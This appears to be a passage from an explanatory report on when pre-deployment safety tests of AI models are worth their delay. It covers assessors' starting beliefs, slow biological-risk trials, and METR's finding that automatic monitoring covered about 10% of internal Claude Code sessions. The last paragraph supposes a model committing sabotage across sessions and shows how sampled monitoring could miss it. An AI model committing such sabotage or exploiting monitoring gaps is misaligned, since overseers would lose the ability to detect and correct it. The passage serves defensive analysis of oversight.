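In the first and last rows, the test has no value because the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. It has some value for any starting belief from about 0.3% to 66%, so two assessors who put the chance of danger at 1% and 40% can agree to run it. This helps when nobody can defend a precise starting belief, but the value of the test, and so how long it is worth waiting for, still depends on that belief.

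The calculation assumes that the test is a good guide to real use. If attackers can easily make a dangerous model fail in ways the testers never try, that model might pass 60% of the time. With a 5% starting belief, the plan would be worth 0.62 units, and the test would add only 0.17. The developer should wait at most about three months, and would probably do better to use the time to design a more realistic test.

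Evidence can also arrive too late to use. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk, but the results were still ambiguous. The company explains that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A result about an old model is still useful if it shows how well quick tests predict real danger, because the developer can run those tests on the next model. Otherwise the developer has to start long studies well before it needs the results, or limit the new model's release until a study finishes.

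Developers can gather some evidence without delaying a model's use. METR found that automatic monitoring covered about 10% of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and recommended raising this to nearly 100%. If five acts of sabotage occur in separate sessions and the monitor checks a random 10% of sessions, it has a 59% chance of missing all five, even if it detects every act in the sessions it checks. Checking every session would remove that gap without interrupting use of the model.
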